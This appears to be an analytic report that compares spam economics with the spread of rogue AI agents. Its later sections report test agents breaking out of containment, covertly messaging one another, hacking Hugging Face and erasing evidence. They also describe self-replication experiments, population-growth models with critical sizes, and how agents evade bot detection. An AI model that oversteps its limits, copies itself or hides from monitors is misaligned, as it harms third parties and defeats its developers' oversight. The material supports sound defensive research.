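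The older figure doesn't fit the newer ones. If 100 billion spam messages made up 88 per cent of email around 2010, all other email came to about 14 billion messages a day. By 2023, non-spam email would have been 187 billion messages a day, more than 13 times as much. Yet total email grew by only 40 per cent between 2017 and 2025 in Ellis and Brandl's figures. The older and newer estimates almost certainly use different counting methods. Spam estimates from the years between don't form a clear trend either. A security company put spam at 54 billion messages a day in 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Email spam*, and MacKeeper's *How Many Emails Are Sent per Day?* quotes 88.88 billion for September 2021.

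Spam's share of email is easier to follow, because the security company Kaspersky has published it for years. Statista's *Spam share of global email traffic 2011-2023* (2024) uses Kaspersky's data, which cover the mail that Kaspersky's products filter. Kaspersky's figure fell by 27 percentage points, from 72.1 per cent in 2012, according to Fortune's *Why email spam is on the decline* (2013), to 44.99 per cent in 2025 (Kaspersky (2026)). The fall from 88 per cent looks larger partly because it compares different samples of mail.

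The table multiplies Kaspersky's share by the estimate of all email for the same year.

| Year | All email per day | Spam's share | Spam per day | Other email per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 269 billion | 56.6% | 152 billion | 117 billion |
| 2023 | 347 billion | 45.6% | 158 billion | 189 billion |
| 2025 | 376 billion | 45.0% | 169 billion | 207 billion |

On this basis, spam grew by about 11 per cent in eight years, but its share of all email fell because other email grew by 77 per cent. Much of that other email also comes from machines. Hostinger's *Our one-billion-email analysis will make you think differently about your inbox* found that fewer than half of the messages reaching the company's mail service were fit to deliver, and only about 13 per cent of all traffic came from the kinds of sender where a person usually types the message.

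The absolute numbers remain rough. Kaspersky may never see mail that a blocklist has already rejected, and its figure for spam's share in 2025 conflicts with the 51.8 per cent that Ellis and Brandl use. The difference amounts to 26 billion messages a day, more than the whole increase since 2017, so their conclusion that spam's share has started to rise again is doubtful.

### How much spam people see

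In 2003 AOL, then one of the largest American internet providers, blocked about 67 spam emails per inbox per day, up to 80 per cent of its incoming mail (Pew Research Center, 2003). Its users complained bitterly about the small share of spam that got through.

Rao and Reiley assumed that about 1.2 per cent of all spam reached an inbox in 2012, or roughly a billion messages a day. Google now claims that Gmail lets through less than 0.1 per cent. If every provider did as well, people would see about 92 per cent less spam than in 2012 from the same volume sent. The number of messages sent is therefore a poor guide to how much spam people put up with, although Google's figure is self-reported and smaller providers probably do worse.

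People also lose mail they wanted. Motherboard's *Spam Is Dead, Long Live Spam* reports that just over half the messages in its writer's spam folder weren't spam, though most were advertisements for daily deals. It cites a 2011 Osterman Research estimate that false positives cost American businesses $10 billion in lost productivity, but calls numbers from security firms "generally suspect".

### The hundred-to-one estimate

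Rao and Reiley divided the cost that spam imposes on others by the revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise. They called the result the externality ratio. The campaign blog Stop Junk Mail (2012) reconstructed their calculation of the time people lose:

90 billion messages a day × 1.2% × 365 days = 394 billion messages a year

394 billion × 5 seconds = 547.5 million hours

547.5 million hours × $25 an hour = $13.7 billion

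Rao and Reiley then added $6.5 billion for anti-spam software, extra servers and the staff to run them. This brings the total to just over $20 billion, about two thirds of which is users' time. The total is about 100 times the spammers' revenue of $200 million.

In an earlier version of the article, Reiley and Rao compared the harm that spam and other activities do to others with the gain to those responsible. They estimated that spam's ratio of harm to gain was three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars. Spam's ratio is higher than car theft's because a spammer wastes a few seconds of a great many people's time and makes almost nothing from any of them, while a car thief gets something worth a fair part of what the owner loses.

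Other estimates of the cost varied widely and were usually higher. In 2003, Pew found estimates ranging from $50 to $1,400 per worker per year. Ferris Research, whose work Rao and Reiley used for the cost of defence, put the worldwide total at $130 billion in 2009. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, told MIT Technology Review that many private companies' reports on cybercrime were "basically marketing brochures". Rao and Reiley had no security product to sell, but they worked for large email providers, and their estimate contains a good deal of guesswork.

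### How far the ratio could be wrong

The economist Joshua Gans published his conference comments on the article in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* After asking a few people, he thought that dealing with a spam email took about one second, not five, which cuts the cost of users' time from $14 billion to $2.8 billion. He also noted that the $6.5 billion for defence was about the annual revenue of Symantec, and that businesses' spending on security is income for security companies. Economists would count the labour and equipment as a cost to society, but not the companies' profits.

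The blog Stop Junk Mail objected that Rao and Reiley had used American wages to value the time lost to spam worldwide. Their article is inconsistent on this point. Its abstract attributes the cost to "American firms and consumers", while a passage quoted by the New Statesman refers to the total costs of spam worldwide. The blog also doubted that the lost time was worth anything. If Americans had received all the spam that got through, each would have lost 22 seconds a day, worth 15 cents, and few people would have spent those seconds working.

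The table shows what happens to the ratio under these objections. The share of recipients in the last row is only an illustration.

| Assumption | Users' time | Defence | Total | Ratio to $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds each, all recipients American | $14 billion | $6.5 billion | $20.5 billion | about 100 |
| 1 second each, all recipients American | $2.8 billion | $6.5 billion | $9.3 billion | about 47 |
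| 1 second each, one recipient in five American | $0.6 billion | $6.5 billion | $7.1 billion | about 35 |

Even if users' time were worth nothing, defence alone would cost more than 30 times spam's revenue. Spam therefore costs others far more than it earns, unless the figure for defence is badly wrong. The exact ratio matters less, and it depends on whose income is counted. The operators of the Grum botnet earned nearly $3 million a year and sent almost a fifth of the world's spam, according to MIT Technology Review. A fifth of the $20 billion cost is $4 billion, more than 1,000 times what they earned.

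The calculation omits the money that fraud victims lose and the cost of lost legitimate mail, although Rao and Reiley list lost mail among the harms. Including either would raise the total.

### Defence costs more than the crime

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton et al., 2012) found a similar imbalance for online crime in general. The UK Ministry of Defence requested the study because people suspected that earlier ones exaggerated the problem. Clayton (2020), a co-author, summarised the results as rough costs per person. Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars, and older frauds that had moved online, such as bank fraud, cost tens of dollars. Crimes that depend on the internet cost about 10 cents, but people spent around $100 on defence.

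Most of the same team repeated the study in 2019 and got much the same result. They recommended spending less on precautions such as antivirus software and more on responding to crime, according to the summary quoted in *The Cost of Cybercrime* (Schneier, 2019). They thought governments were particularly bad at prosecuting people who run infrastructure for other criminals, a description that fits botnet operators.

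High spending on defence isn't necessarily wasteful, because losses might be much larger without it. Rao and Reiley estimated that if firms stopped investing in protection, people would receive 100 times as much spam, costing over $1 trillion a year. They didn't take the number literally, since few people would keep using email under those conditions. Gans concluded that the $8 billion to $20 billion a year is best understood as the price of open email, which lets strangers write to each other. He wondered whether it was worth paying when people could use closed systems that accept messages only from those they know.

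### Why the volume settles

A spammer keeps sending as long as he expects the next million messages to earn more than they cost. When spam becomes more profitable, more people send it. They compete for the same few buyers and attract more attention from defenders, until the least successful campaigns are no longer profitable. When defences improve, those campaigns end first and the rest continue.

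Spam also continues to have buyers. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat commercial spam that neither deceives people nor carries malware as advertising, and argue from people's behaviour that there is a "non-trivial demand" for it.

Better filters can make spammers send more. Suppose a spammer wants to reach each person once, values each person reached at half a cent, and pays $20 per million messages.

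| Spam stopped by the filter | Messages sent per person reached | Cost per person reached | Worth sending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.02 cents | yes |
| 99% | 100 | 0.2 cents | yes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 2 cents | no |

When a filter goes from blocking 90 per cent of spam to blocking 99 per cent, the spammer sends ten times as many messages to reach the same number of people. He stops only after the next improvement. A spammer with his own botnet pays less per message and might continue even then. This is a deduction from the costs, and it doesn't show how often real spammers have behaved this way. But it explains how the amount of spam sent can stay high while the amount seen falls.

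Spammers' costs also fall as they find cheaper ways around a defence. Email providers tried to stop programs from opening accounts by setting puzzles, like those in Gates's forecast, that only a human could solve. Spammers hired people in low-wage countries to solve them. Rao and Reiley, quoted by Conversable Economist, report that the advertised price fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009. In 2011 Yahoo received 2.5 million applications for new accounts a day, closed a quarter of the accounts immediately and another quarter within a week. Spammers also used accounts to influence the filters by voting that messages were "not spam". In four months of 2009, 63 per cent of Yahoo's "not spam" votes came from users who had never reported any spam.

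Meanwhile, ordinary advertisers had found Facebook cheaper than spam. In Fortune's 2013 article, Kaspersky estimated that one click on a link cost about $4.45 by spam and 10 cents by Facebook advertisement. The Storm experiment suggests a lower price for spam, but still one above Facebook's. Storm's pharmacy campaign needed about 33,000 messages per visit, which would cost between 66 cents and $1.65 at the market prices that Rao and Reiley report. Anyone with a product that Facebook would accept therefore had little reason to use spam, while fraudsters and sellers of illegal goods had fewer alternatives.

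### Has spam been suppressed, or has it changed form?

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025 in complaints to the FBI, 26 per cent more than the year before, and fraud made up 85 per cent of the total (Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026)). The 2015 total was about $1 billion, according to ASIS International. Complaints rose from 288,000 to just over a million in the same period, so the average loss per complaint grew about sixfold.

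Investment fraud caused the largest losses in 2025, at $8.6 billion, and business email compromise came second, at $3 billion, according to the FBI. Complaints about phishing were the most numerous, at 191,561, though they had fallen slightly (dmarcian's *2025 Internet Crime Report*).

The number of messages is a poor measure of harm, because a filter can stop nearly all pharmacy spam and still miss a single fraudulent message that costs a company a large sum. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, which makes the average loss about $123,000. Storm's pharmacy advertisements produced $7.86 in sales per million messages, so Storm would have had to send almost 16 billion of them to bring in as much as one average case.

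The externality ratio doesn't capture this change. In a fraud, the criminal gains most of what the victim directly loses. If fraud of the same total cost replaced pharmacy spam, the ratio would fall sharply, although society would be no better off.

The figures don't establish that filters drove spammers from pills to fraud. The FBI sorts losses by type of crime, not by how the criminal first made contact. Business email compromise accounts for only about 15 per cent of the total, and investment fraudsters often find their victims on social media, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the 2019 study by Anderson, Clayton and others, found that about half of all property crime was by then online, and suggested that crime had moved there rather than fallen. Most of the increase may therefore come from fraudsters who never advertised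 pills. People may also have become more willing to report fraud, though many victims still don't report it.

Spam has spread to channels other than email. Ellis and Brandl quote an estimate by Robokiller, which sells a blocking app, that Americans received 78 billion automated spam texts in the first half of 2023, or about 430 million a day. Email is still the most common channel in their own survey, where 49 per cent of people said they received most of their spam by email, compared with 26.5 per cent by phone call and 14.7 per cent by text.

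Defenders seem to have suppressed bulk advertising by email but made much less progress against fraud. Filters and sender reputation work best against large numbers of identical messages. A fraudster who earns $123,000 from one reply can afford to write to each target separately, or phone them.

### Was the settlement a political choice?

In her essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Rebecca Coyne partly blames Congress for the amount of spam Americans now put up with. Before the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, 36 states had passed laws against spam. Of these, 22 required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, which would have made filtering easy, and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware went furthest and prohibited unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to it beforehand.

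The CAN-SPAM Act overrode these laws, except where they dealt with deception. It banned misleading subject lines and some methods of collecting addresses, and required senders to include a postal address and a way to unsubscribe. Companies could therefore email anyone until that person objected. The act relied mainly on the Federal Trade Commission for enforcement but gave it no extra money or staff. Internet providers could sue, as Microsoft, AOL, Yahoo and Earthlink did in March 2004 (CBC), but individuals and most businesses could not. Congress also rejected Representative Ed Markey's proposal for a law that would cover wireless messages before they became a problem.

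Coyne points out that Congress had treated fax advertisements differently. It banned unsolicited ones in 1991, and the courts upheld the ban because the advertisers shifted their costs to the recipients. Email spam does the same. Supporters of the CAN-SPAM Act replied that email crosses state borders and that legitimate companies couldn't follow dozens of different laws.

MX Logic's finding that 97 per cent of spam broke the law in 2004 supports Coyne's view that the act failed. It also weakens her case for a stricter one, because people who ignored a requirement to offer an unsubscribe link would probably not have asked for consent either. AOL saw 10 per cent more spam from abroad in the same year. Ellis and Brandl report that by December 2025, 32.5 per cent of spam came from Russian addresses, 19.1 per cent from Chinese ones and 10.57 per cent from American ones. Even an American address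 may belong to a hijacked computer whose controller lives elsewhere. A right to sue is little use against someone whom nobody can identify, or who can ignore the judgment, as Spamhaus at first ignored the one e360 won against it.

Stricter rules would have had more effect on companies that use their real names, because they can't easily ignore a court. Much of the mail that people find annoying comes from these companies. In 2024, Google and Yahoo showed that such senders could offer one-click unsubscribing, which Congress could have required two decades earlier. The law could also have reached foreign spammers through American banks, as Levchenko and colleagues proposed, without cooperation from Russia or Azerbaijan. Coyne is therefore probably right that the United States could have had less spam, though the largest missed opportunity was blocking payments to spammers rather than requiring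 consent from recipients.

### Is it stable?

Large email providers keep paying for the defences because a provider that stopped filtering would soon lose its users. Gans noted that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had gained market share because their size made their filters better, and that security companies earn money from the fight against spam. He doubted that the security companies wanted a permanent solution, and thought the providers would do no more than their users demanded. These incentives support continued suppression but do little to encourage eradication. They have lasted for more than twenty years with little help from governments, despite large changes in how spammers work.

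The arrangement is less stable against fraud, because the companies that filter email don't bear most of the losses. Users notice when their inboxes fill with advertisements, and can move to another provider. When a company wires $123,000 to a fraudster, the company or sometimes its bank bears the loss. Email providers do block phishing, but stopping the last few convincing messages is worth less to them than to the victims.

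## What would make a rogue AI population grow, shrink or persist?

A rogue AI population grows when its agents set up new agents faster than it loses existing ones. Nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population by mid-November 2026, but agents under test had escaped their restricted environments and broken into other organisations' computers. In laboratory experiments, models had also copied themselves from one machine to the next. Spam settled at a steady level partly because additional senders had to compete for the same few buyers. The simplest model of an AI population doesn't include this kind of competition, so the population in it either dies out or keeps growing.

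### What a rogue agent needs

METR described the threat of "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The main resource is computing power, and an agent may need an income to pay for it.

Computing power is harder to find for an AI agent than for a spam bot, which runs on an ordinary home PC. Air and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run because their developers publish the parameters. Even the smallest ran on a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the largest used two. An agent could rent such machines, steal access to them or break into them. Criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, and Crawley and Tanaka (2026) regard this as a precedent in *Ecology of AI Agents*.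 An agent on hijacked machines could do without an income because, like a botnet's operator, it wouldn't pay for the electricity.

The agent also has to avoid being shut down. It can run out of money, lose access to its computer or attract a defender's attention. Spreading to more machines helps it survive because, as Air and colleagues point out, defenders then have to disable every copy.

AI companies have nevertheless given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped self-replication from the list of triggers. OpenAI moved self-replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so the capability no longer affects decisions about releasing a model.

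### What had happened by late 2026

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes several events that news reports tend to confuse. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a computer, as human hackers do. Breaking out means that an agent leaves the environment where its developers meant to confine it. In a full escape, the agent would keep running where its developers couldn't stop it. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that agents had already broken in and broken out, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

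His main example is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From May 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on difficult hacking exercises. It intended many of them to work separately and without free internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and get online. Nobody had assigned them Hugging Face as a target, but according to Sharma (2026), in *From chatbots to hackers*, they entered its systems on 10 and 11 July, ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private information. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the activity against Hugging Face.

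In Sourbut's terms, the agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They did not fully escape, because the models still depended on OpenAI's computers and the company could switch them off. Alan Woodward, quoted in Scientific American, denied that this was "really running amok", since the agents were pursuing a test that people had set them. But being able to switch the agents off was of little use until OpenAI noticed what they were doing, and the company later admitted that it hadn't monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important.

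Other incidents followed the same pattern. 80,000 Hours reports that METR had catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions by May 2026, including an OpenAI model that tried to hack METR's own infrastructure. The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents using Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and erased the evidence, according to Fortune (2026). These agents were also under test, but their activity affected real people and organisations.

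Some of the agents' behaviour resembled spam. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on public websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. OpenAI classed this as "lower-severity abuse" and said in September that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (KPBS, 2026) quotes the state's claim that the company had admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more often than it had disclosed publicly. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes these incidents as escapes from containment. Neither phrase implies a full escape, and no court has yet examined the claim.

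The lack of a confirmed population is only moderately reassuring, because the companies have been slow to find their own incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The AI agents it used for the search missed a fourth incident, from January. A population outside the companies' computers would be harder to find, since nobody would have a complete record of its activity.

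### Can models copy themselves?

An agent that fully escaped would still have to reproduce to start a population. RepliBench, a set of tests published by Black and colleagues in 2025, divides this ability into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (its parameters), installing them on new computers and staying there. On 15 of RepliBench's 20 types of task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That standard is lenient, because a model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each attempt would meet it if the attempts were independent. RepliBench also scored each task separately, so a good result doesn't show that a model could carry out the whole sequence.

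In May 2026, Air and colleagues told an agent to break into a second computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

| Model doing the copying | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
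| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The researchers report the first set of figures, which is more relevant here because a model that refuses to copy itself won't start a population. The smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one and needed only one processor instead of two.

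The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, the researchers gave an agent in Canada a single instruction and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

These results overstate what the agents could do outside a laboratory. Each target had one easy flaw and no other defences, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes the team's simulation, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, assuming the same success rates and unlimited targets. The researchers call this an upper limit, because a real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful processors,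 and good defences would stop most attempts immediately. They also expect these obstacles to weaken as models improve.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in long tasks, which would be a serious handicap for an agent that had to keep itself running for months. But it also found that models were getting better at telling a test from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities.

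A model that can copy itself may never try. In a 2025 study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a group of computers. In a 2024 study, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. In both studies, researchers set up conditions that encouraged copying, so the results don't show how often models would try it in ordinary use.

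### When additions outpace losses

In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka modelled population growth. They count only running agents that can help add others, and a controller that directs several sub-agents counts as one agent. New members may be copies of existing agents, different models, or agents that were already running and then joined.

In the simplest version, every agent tries on its own to add others during a fixed interval. The model uses three quantities:

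- q is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- κ is the average number of agents that a success adds.
- μ is the share of existing agents that the population loses in each interval.

With N agents, the expected change per interval is

κqN − μN

The population grows only if q, the share of agents that succeed in each interval, exceeds μ/κ. If each success adds two agents (κ = 2) and the population loses a tenth of its agents per interval (μ = 0.1), the threshold is 5 per cent. A population of 1,000 then loses 100 agents per interval and needs 50 successes to replace them. If q is 6 per cent, the agents add 120, so the population grows by 2 per cent per interval and doubles in about 35 intervals. If q is 4 per cent, they add only 80, and the population halves in about the same time.

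The threshold doesn't depend on the number of agents, because additions and losses both increase in proportion to that number. Defenders can raise the threshold by increasing losses or reducing what each success is worth. If they double μ to 0.2 or halve κ to 1, the agents need a 10 per cent success rate to maintain their numbers. If κ is no larger than μ, the population can't grow even if every attempt succeeds.

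We can't tell from the copying experiment whether a real rogue population would grow. Each success there added one agent, so κ was 1, and with μ = 0.1 the threshold would be 10 per cent. The larger Qwen model's success rate was above that at 19 per cent, but it fell below the threshold in later rounds of copying, to 9 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third, where the targets had different flaws. Against well-defended computers q would be lower still, and nobody has measured μ for rogue agents.

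### How collaboration creates a critical size

The Hugging Face attack suggests that agents don't always work alone. In Crawley and Tanaka's second version, all the agents work together on one attempt per interval, and a success adds κ agents for every existing one. The chance of success, now called p, rises with the size of the population because more agents can explore more possibilities and share their findings. The population grows only if p exceeds μ/κ, so a large group may grow even if a smaller group of identical agents would not.

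In some species, a population that falls below a critical size dies out because its members depend on one another's help. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

Crawley and Tanaka describe the benefit of numbers with the formula

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate that somebody has measured with a group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

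critical size = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the threshold is 20 per cent and β is 0.035. Each doubling then reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent of its previous value. The critical size is

16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

The table shows how the population would change at different sizes, with κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1 chosen to match the 20 per cent threshold.

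| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see their number fall, and might wrongly conclude that 1,000 would be safe too. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that companies increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure how p changes and repeat the tests for each new model. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on security tasks only for groups of up to 16.

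The critical size is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the example's other values unchanged, the critical size would be about 1,780 agents at the lowest value of β and 88 at the highest. Each fit rests on three data points, and exploiting a flaw is only part of setting up a new agent, so a company can't use the example to work out how many agents it can safely run.

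### What the model assumes

Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and don't offer it as a forecast. The version with collaboration depends on these assumptions:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- A successful joint attempt adds agents in proportion to the population's size.
- Computers, stolen access and agents that could be recruited never become scarce, so κ is constant.
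- The population loses the same share of its agents in every interval, however large it is.
- κ is larger than μ.
- A joint attempt is a search through possible sequences of steps. Each further step the agents look ahead solves the same share of the remaining cases but multiplies the work.
- The useful work that agents do together increases in proportion to their number.

The last assumption is optimistic for the agents, since large groups duplicate work and spend time on coordination. If useful work grows more slowly than the population, as population to the power of 0.72, the critical size rises from 463 to about 1,714. If useful work reaches a ceiling because all messages pass through one bottleneck, populations of every size may shrink when collaboration is weak.

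The equations also describe averages. A population of three agents could lose all three by chance in a single interval, even if populations of that size would grow on average.

### What could hold a population at a low level

Neither version of the model has a stable low population level. When the agents work alone, their number stays constant only if q is exactly μ/κ, and any change in q starts growth or decline. When they collaborate, a population of exactly 463 would stay constant, but it would begin to die out if it lost a few agents and to grow if it gained a few. Defenders therefore could not hold a threat of this kind at an endemic level. They would have to push it below the threshold, and it would then disappear.

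A rogue population would tend towards a stable size if its loss rate rose as it grew. A larger population attracts more attention, and defenders who have learned to recognise one agent can look for others like it. Suppose that in each interval the agents add 12 per cent to their number and lose 10 per cent, plus another percentage point for every 100 agents. At 200 agents, additions and losses both equal 12 per cent, so the population would move towards 200 whether it started above or below that number.

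Scarce resources have a similar effect. Suppose each agent needs its own machine, and κ falls linearly from 2 towards zero as agents occupy the vulnerable machines. With q = 6 per cent and μ = 0.1, additions equal losses at κ = 1.67, when agents hold a sixth of the machines. If there are 12,000 vulnerable machines, the population levels off at 2,000 agents. Scarcity therefore keeps the population low only if there are few vulnerable machines.

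Crawley and Tanaka mention changes in κ and μ as possible extensions, and they work out one case in which the population has an upper limit. If agents in large groups get in one another's way so much that their useful work declines, the population in their example grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents. Above 2,610 it shrinks, so a growing population would settle at about that size. But they point out that agents could avoid the congestion by splitting into smaller groups, which would remove the limit.

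### A steady inflow of new agents

A population can also persist if new agents keep arriving from outside. They might escape from companies, or people might release them deliberately, which Air and colleagues treat as a separate threat. Most spam defences face the same problem, since spammers can replace a lost botnet by infecting new PCs. Crawley and Tanaka don't include such an inflow, but it is simple to add one to their equation for independent agents.

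Suppose s new agents arrive in each interval. The population stops changing when arrivals and additions together equal losses:

s + κqN = μN

N = s / (μ − κq)

This works only if κq is smaller than μ, so that the population would die out without the inflow. The table uses s = 10 and μ = 0.1.

| Agents added per existing agent (κq) | Level with 10 arrivals per interval | Level with 5 arrivals |
|---|---|---|
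| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.09 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.099 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 or more | no limit | no limit |

This is an endemic level, like that of tuberculosis in the United States. Halving the inflow always halves the level, but a small increase in losses can reduce it by more when the agents are close to replacing themselves. With κq = 0.09 and 10 arrivals, raising losses from 10 to 12 per cent cuts the level from 1,000 to 333. A small improvement in the agents' abilities has the opposite effect, so a low level could rise sharply within a year even if defenders did no worse.

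If the inflow stopped, the population would die out, but not necessarily soon. It would halve in about 14 intervals with κq = 0.05, and in about 69 with κq = 0.09. Stopping the inflow for good would be hard while people could still start new agents from open-weight models or stored copies.

No one knows how many new AIs would join a rogue population over time, and no full escape had come to light by November 2026. The incidents at AI companies show only that rare failures can add up over many runs. Anthropic's first three cases occurred in 141,006 test runs, a rate of about 21 per million. These cases were break-ins during faulty tests, and presumably only a small fraction of such incidents would lead to a full escape.

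Inflow is more dangerous if the newcomers collaborate with the agents already there. In the example with a critical size of 463, two arrivals per interval would hold the population at just under 80. With three, losses would never catch up with gains, and the population would grow past 463. After that, it would keep growing even if the inflow stopped. The limit is about 2.4 arrivals per interval, and defenders who saw a steady population of 80 could not easily tell how close they were to it.

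## Which defences against spam have a counterpart against rogue AI?

All four main defences against spam have a counterpart for rogue AI, and companies already run parts of each. The counterparts work best against agents that use a commercial model over the internet, because the company supplying the model can cut them off. They are weakest against agents that run an open-weight model on hijacked computers, since these agents don't depend on a supplier or pay anyone.

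### Filtering: what a rogue agent has to pass through

A spam message does no harm until a mailbox provider delivers it, so the provider can check every message at a point the spammer can't avoid. A rogue agent's actions don't all pass through one such point. Its phishing emails go through the same spam filters as anyone else's, but if it posts on a forum or opens an account, it is the website that can check it. If it breaks into a computer, the only defences it faces may be those the owner has installed.

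Many websites buy protection against bots from companies such as Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large number of sites and can therefore compare visits across them, much as Gmail compares messages across accounts. In a recent test, however, Cloudflare detected only one of seven AI browsing agents. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. They ran the seven agents, which included ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, about 1,000 times each and had 56 students do the same tasks. Technical details of the browser were of limited use because several agents used the same browser, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. The researchers' own classifier detected all seven agents.

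These agents were ordinary products doing routine tasks, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would detect an agent with a reason to hide. Wang and colleagues also expect that later agents may behave more like people.

Some browsing agents run on the user's own computer, so their requests come from a home internet connection. Mail servers can refuse all mail sent directly from home connections, but websites can't block those connections because most of their human visitors use them.

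Recognising an agent also doesn't reveal whether anyone controls it. AI bots made up 8.7 per cent of web-page traffic in 2025, according to Cloudflare figures quoted by Wang and colleagues, and much of that traffic was harmless. Suppose a website gets a million visits a day, 87,000 of them from AI agents, and 10 of those agents are rogue. A filter that caught 99 per cent of the rogue agents and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would raise about 880 alarms, of which 870 would be false. That filter is hypothetical, and a rogue agent and a legitimate one that use the same software would probably type and scroll in the same way, so a website couldn't distinguish them by their behaviour on the page.

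Spam filters also learn from the millions of people who press "Report spam". A website's operators may never find out that they served a rogue agent, so they have no comparable examples to train a filter on.

### Reputation: signed identities for agents

Websites could judge agents by their record if each agent had an identity that others couldn't forge. The leading scheme is Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard that Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, wrote for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The scheme works as follows:

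1. An agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. On later visits, the website can recognise the address and admit, slow or block the agent.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), which proposes a similar scheme, compares its signatures with DKIM for email. As with DKIM, a valid signature proves that someone with the right key signed the request, but not who runs the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An agent with a bad record can also abandon its web address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed their scheme for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

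Email providers made authentication more useful by combining it with shared blocklists and rules for bulk senders, but Web Bot Auth includes no way for one website to warn another about an agent. Websites also can't insist on signatures as Gmail does for bulk mail, because people's browsers don't sign their requests. Meunier and Major point out that a website can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is a person, an agent or an older program.

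Signatures could still make filtering easier. In the example above, suppose 95 per cent of the legitimate agents carry a signature from an operator the website trusts, and the filter checks only agents without one. It would then wrongly flag about 44 legitimate agents instead of 870, and nearly one alarm in five would be correct. This would work only if rogue agents couldn't obtain a trusted operator's signature.

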